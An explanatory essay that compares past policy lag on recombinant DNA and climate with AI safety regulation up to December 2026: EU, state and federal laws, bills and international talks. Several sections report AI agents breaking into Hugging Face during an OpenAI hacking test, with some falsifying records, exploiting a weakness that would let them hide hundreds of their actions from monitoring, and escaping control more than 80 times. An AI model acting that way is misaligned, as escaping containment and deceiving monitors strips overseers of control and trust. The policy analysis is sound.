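As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, joined by a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions proportionate to the estimated hazard, and to hold off on a few experiments. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines based on these principles. The guidelines set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks, and required weakened bacteria for many of the riskier experiments. One such strain needed nutrients that it could get only in a laboratory.

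The guidelines came 33 months after the first letter in *Science* and 23 months after the second. Comparing this with the 26-year climate lag makes the biologists look somewhat better than they should, because the guidelines weren't a binding rule in the sense used for Kyoto. NIH could withdraw a scientist's grant but had no power over a company that didn't take its money.

The first binding rule came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research. In the summer of 1976 the city halted the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to study them. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory and added some requirements.

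Congress came close to passing a law but didn't. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, and Senator Edward Kennedy's would have set up a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Other researchers had recently concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, which helped their case. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in the autumn of 1977. NIH began to loosen the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments required only ordinary precautions.

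Watson came to regret having signed, and people who think AI warnings are overblown can fairly cite this case as an inaccurate warning that insiders had to take back. But checking seems to have required little sacrifice, since most laboratories lost seven months on a limited set of experiments and the scientists who feared the worst found out fairly quickly that they were wrong.

The case is both encouraging and discouraging about policy lag. A hypothetical danger with no victims led to national rules in under two years because the researchers themselves had asked for them. Some of them then helped stop Congress from making those rules law. They may well have been right, given what they had learned by then. But if the hazard had been real, the country would have faced it with guidelines that didn't apply to private companies.

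### Scientists with grants and companies with investors

The biologists were in a much better position to stop than AI developers are.

| | Biologists, 1974 to 1976 | AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Laboratories around the world, together | One company at a time |
| How long | About seven months for most of the affected work | From 11 days to at least six weeks for the latest pauses |
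| Who paid for the work | Mostly governments, through grants | Investors and customers |
| Who set the terms for resuming | Scientists at Asilomar, then NIH | Each company |

Most of the scientists depended on public grants, so NIH could attach its rules to that money without waiting for Congress. Other scientists reviewed their applications and read their papers, and would probably have noticed a forbidden experiment, since a biologist had to publish a discovery to get any credit for it. No agency funds the training of frontier models on that scale. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale in November, and those investors expect a return. An outsider would also have trouble noticing a secret training run.

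Being second to a discovery could damage a biologist's career, but the 1974 pause covered everyone, so a scientist who observed it didn't expect to fall behind rivals. Anthropic has no such assurance. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a pause long enough to make a real difference to safety could use up most of that lead.

Commercial pressure also weakened the biologists' restraint once it arrived. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. Early the next year, scientists at the University of California in San Francisco who were competing to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH hadn't yet approved.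 They later said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

Genentech had an easier route to human insulin. It used genes that chemists had built from scratch, which were not subject to the strict rules for DNA taken from human cells, and it announced success in September 1978. A Harvard team working with natural human DNA had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed. These shortcuts harmed no one because the hazard was small. But they suggest that the voluntary system worked best in its first two years, before there was much money to make. In AI, there was a lot of money to make well before the companies began to pause.

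Biologists and the AI companies also differed in how they could tell when it was safe to continue. Biologists could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was much less infectious in that form than the virus itself. OpenAI ran a similar kind of test when it used agents to attack its own defenses, and it found flaws. But passing that test shows only that those agents couldn't get out unnoticed, and the next model may be better at escaping. Outside checks have also been partial. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*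 (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

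## How long AI rules have taken so far

OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research examine its systems, though no American law required it to. By December 2026 several governments had made AI developers publish safety plans and report serious accidents. Illinois had ordered outside audits starting in 2028, and the European Union could take a dangerous model off the market. No government had limited how capable a model its own companies could build. As with climate change, how long AI policy has lagged depends on which of these steps counts as the response.

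### Safety plans and accident reports

The first American rule for frontier models was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. It required developers to tell the government about the training and safety tests of their largest models. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Such an order doesn't need Congress's agreement, so a president can issue one within months and the next president can cancel it.

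The European Union took longer but produced sturdier rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and policing. The proposal included very little about general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and legislators added most of those rules after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for new general-purpose models began a year later. Developers have to document their models. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the developer normally also has to test it for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, a little over five years after the proposal, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

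The rules the Act was originally written around will apply later. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, and duties for AI inside products such as medical devices were due in August 2027. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a National Law Review report that month. These duties have little to do with loss of control, so the postponement doesn't weaken the rules for frontier models. But any estimate of lag that relies on a future date is uncertain, because the date may move.

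California passed a weaker AI bill a year after its governor vetoed a stronger one. SB 1047, which the legislature approved in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to keep the ability to shut them down, hire outside auditors every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest models. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two, and an analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch."

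SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize what they found about a model's catastrophic risks when they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In Europe, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

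Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The reason is SB 53's definition of an incident, which lists four kinds. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A lawyer could argue that the fourth kind applies, because ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception, and some of the agents did falsify records. The Institute for Law & AI considers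 it "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered a duty to report under this definition, which New York and Illinois also use. California's officials read the definition as not requiring a report, and the public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

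### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators passed that June would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Legislators in both California and New York had approved a rule against releasing dangerous models, but the laws their governors signed don't include one. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

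Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors must have relevant skills and no conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted version of their findings. The auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, two years later than audits would have begun under California's vetoed bill. Summaries of the law differ on whether incident reporting starts in 2027 or 2028.

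Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the software vendor Carahsoft. The agents broke into Hugging Face five days later. SB 315, the strictest American law on frontier models, was therefore not a response to the break-in, which people now cite as the reason to have such a law.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises companies on such laws, thinks the three states have set a national standard in practice, because a developer won't build separate models for Illinois and Ohio. That's an advantage of having so few developers. When a few large states regulate power stations, stations in other states can keep operating as before.

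### Who can stop a model?

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has had this power, the strongest any Western government holds over frontier models, only since August 2026. But Article 2 exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, so it's uncertain whether the Commission could have done anything about the July break-in.

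Since August 2023, less than three months after the statement on extinction, China has required security reviews of chatbots offered to the public. The reviews focus mostly on the chatbots' answers about political subjects. China's speed is good evidence that a government can control the release of AI products when it wants to, though China wasn't acting on the risk of extinction.

The closest thing to a legal limit on AI development is the US restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022. The United States relaxed the policy in December 2025 by allowing sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, then in November 2026 acted against Chinese developers that were renting restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These rules can slow Chinese developers, but they don't limit what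 US companies can build, and they are partly meant to keep US companies ahead.

### Counting the years

The table gives the number of calendar years from each of four possible warnings to the first lasting rule of each strength in Europe or the United States. The audit column assumes that Illinois's audit requirement starts on schedule.

| Counting from | To required disclosure (EU, 2025) | To a power to stop a model (EU, 2026) | To outside audits (Illinois, 2028) | To a limit on development |
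|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | 65 | 66 | 68 | none yet |
| Good, 1965 | 60 | 61 | 63 | none yet |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 11 | 12 | 14 | none yet |
| Statement on extinction, 2023 | 2 | 3 | 5 | none yet |

The top two rows are no more useful than the row for Arrhenius in the climate table, but the choice between the bottom two matters a great deal. Bostrom's book set out the argument for loss of control nine years before the heads of the companies endorsed the warning, and a government that took it seriously could have started on rules then. But no model in 2014 could do much, and it's hard to say what a law would have regulated.

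For the bottom row, SB 53 is a better example than the EU's Act, because work on the Act began before the statement. SB 53's sponsor introduced it in January 2025, and its text names loss of control as a danger. It took effect 31 months after the statement.

### Congress after the break-in

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

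Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill most closely tied to the break-in might not have covered it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The break-in began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

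*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates would rather make monitoring mandatory than ask for a kill switch, and quotes him as saying that AI systems can't yet grab computers and resist being shut down. The events of July mostly support him. OpenAI was able to stop the attack but slow to notice it, and until it did, an official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known there was a reason to.

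The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would require audits, incident reports and regular safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk." Because internal use is included, a suspension could apply to a research model.

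The two sponsors had circulated an earlier draft in June, before the break-in. The main dispute was over its plan to override state rules for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. The bill as introduced would still stop states from adding duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and SB 315. A weak federal law of this kind could leave the country with fewer binding rules than it has now. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to it when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December.

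In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the only one of these bills that would limit AI development. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Existing models can do the first two, at least to some extent, so the bill's reach depends heavily on how many of the criteria a model has to meet.

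Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried something much smaller. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required companies to build in a way for people to shut down their systems, but left the companies in control of it. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it through a shortcut called unanimous consent. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably until the new Congress met. The Senate blocked his bill as well, but any single senator can block a unanimous consent request, so this is weak evidence of how many senators opposed the bill.

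Republican leaders mostly didn't want a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police," and Trump called the alarm a "hoax," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed his accord with six technology companies, which promised to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their work. The accord addresses some of the same issues as Illinois's law, but it has no penalties and no court can enforce it.

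### The election and the data centers

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

People arguing for AI safety laws have already cited that figure, but it is weak support for their case. The question combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. The pollsters also didn't ask what voters wanted the government to do. Other polls are a little more direct. In September, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast," and in an October survey cited by the National Law Review, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation.

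The Democrats' majorities are large but not large enough to act alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and he will be in office until January 2029. If he blocks every binding rule and Congress can't override him, the earliest one could come is about two and a half years after the break-in.

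He may not block them all. Obernolte and Moran are Republicans, and the National Law Review suggests that their party's poor result could make its leaders less resistant. Congress can also attach AI rules to a bill the president has to sign, such as the yearly defense bill. In early December, the AI provisions most likely to get into that bill were tighter limits on chip sales to China, which both Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted included.

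The safety bills had stalled in Congress. Lieu hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended on 3 January, when any bill that hasn't passed has to start again, but it was still in committee in late November. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report from 4 December, found no consensus on what a federal law should contain. Members disagreed on whether federal law should override state laws and whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI.

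### Governments talking to each other

The UN has moved much faster on AI than it did on climate change. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, 27 months after the statement on extinction, and the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The equivalent climate panel was created nine years after the Charney report and first reported two years later. A few days after the AI panel reported, delegates from most UN members met in Geneva for a first global dialogue on governing AI.

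Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate*, an opinion essay, calls this work accurate, important and "almost certainly useless." It argues that yearly emissions have risen by more than half since 1990, even though the IPCC has produced excellent reports throughout that time. The essay contends that evidence changes nothing unless it is backed by power, and it urges people who care about these problems to run for office and take power.

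Its point about power is fair, since neither the AI panel nor the Geneva meeting can oblige anyone to do anything. But nobody knows how high emissions would have gone without the IPCC, so the emissions record doesn't prove it useless. Governments adopted the climate convention two years after the first assessment, and it's hard to imagine them negotiating the Kyoto targets without an agreed account of the science. A scientific panel may well be necessary for a treaty, though far from sufficient.

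The United States and China, which between them have nearly all the frontier developers, started their own talks on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue," Axios reported. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. The two sides were due to talk again by November. Such talks sometimes lead to wider agreements. Barack Obama and Xi announced their countries' emissions targets together in November 2014, and the Paris Agreement followed 13 months later, though negotiators had already been meeting for two decades.

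### What the break-in changed

Before 11 July 2026, the EU had duties in force for developers of frontier models, and three American states had enacted laws. In the five months afterward, Congress passed nothing on the safety of these models. The European Commission's power to fine developers and recall models took effect in that period, on a date legislators had set in 2024.

The response to the break-in was mostly bills and requests. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the companies were free to refuse. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September the legislators behind the binding laws in California, New York and Illinois jointly asked the industry to agree on a voluntary pact.

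The quickest action with legal force came from a prosecutor using old laws. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance; the nuisance law dates from the nineteenth century. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were secure while ignoring signs that agents had escaped. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

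Laws this general don't lag in the usual sense, because they existed before anyone had thought of the danger. Bonta filed four months after the attack. But a ruling could take years, and a court can deal only with the company in the case.

Five months after the break-in, it is too early to conclude that it won't lead to binding rules. SB 53 took nearly nine months from introduction to signature, which is fast for a law of its kind. The legislatures in New York and Illinois do most of their work in the first half of the year and hadn't had a regular session since the break-in. Even after the ozone hole was discovered, countries took two years to agree on a treaty.

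The break-in may also get too much credit for the bills. Members of Congress were facing an election in which AI was unpopular, so most had a reason to put their names on a bill. The FRONTIER Act was already on its way before July.

The break-in seems to have changed what legislators were trying to do, at least for a while. The content of their bills is better evidence of its influence than the number of bills. In March, the White House sent Congress a list of priorities for AI legislation that covered children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, but not systems that escape their operators. After July, members proposed shutdown powers, incident reports, standards for tracking AI agents and lawsuits over hacking by agents. Voters' anger about electricity prices can't explain why a congressman would propose letting the government shut down a model.

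The election may have encouraged members to introduce bills in the summer and given their leaders a reason not to hold votes on them in the autumn. In mid-September John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he didn't expect a vote on AI, citing the short time left and the other work to be done.

Congress did vote on data centers. On 15 September, with no AI safety vote in sight, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data-center costs (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). On 1 December the House sent Trump a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. As introduced, it also required federal regulators to protect other customers from the cost of powering data centers. Opponents quoted in Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) think the bill will mostly help the industry build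 more data centers. Public anger had got Congress to act on data centers, but possibly in the opposite direction from the one the public wanted.

The White House was already resisting binding rules in February, when it wrote to a Republican leader in the Utah Senate that a Republican legislator's bill on frontier models was "unfixable." The bill died there after passing a House committee without opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's author then beat a sitting state senator in a primary and will be in the Utah Senate in 2027. Trump's position was about the same in September, when he had agreed to a voluntary accord after an attack by AI agents, but not to a law.

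### Quick by climate standards?

An optimist could say that AI rules have come fast. Industrialized countries first had a legal duty to report on their climate policies 15 years after the Charney report. The equivalent duty for AI came two years after the statement on extinction and was spreading to other states within months. The Kyoto Protocol would be a poorer comparison, because it required emissions cuts, while the AI rules so far are about reporting.

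AI's lead over climate depends heavily on the starting date. Counted from Bostrom's book, disclosure rules took 11 years, only four fewer than for climate. Disclosure is also the easiest category of rule to pass. Most large developers already had safety frameworks when California's SB 53 required them, as stated in the bill's preamble. A rule requiring companies to continue roughly what they already do, and to publish it, meets far less resistance than one requiring them to stop.

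Pessimists point to the table column marked "none yet." The signatories of the 2023 statement were worried about extinction, and no rule so far would keep a company from building a system that could cause it. On this view, the quick laws are like the 1992 convention, with the hard part still to come. The July break-in supports this view, because the state laws in force didn't prevent it or, on the state's own reading, even require OpenAI to report it.

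The AI rules so far require disclosure rather than set limits, as pessimists say, but disclosure can help governments set limits later. The climate convention's reporting system gave governments the figures they needed to write Kyoto's targets. California's reports could do the same for AI if they recorded the right events. The state's Office of Emergency Services starts publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027, but the first will probably leave out the attack on Hugging Face unless the definition of a critical safety incident changes.
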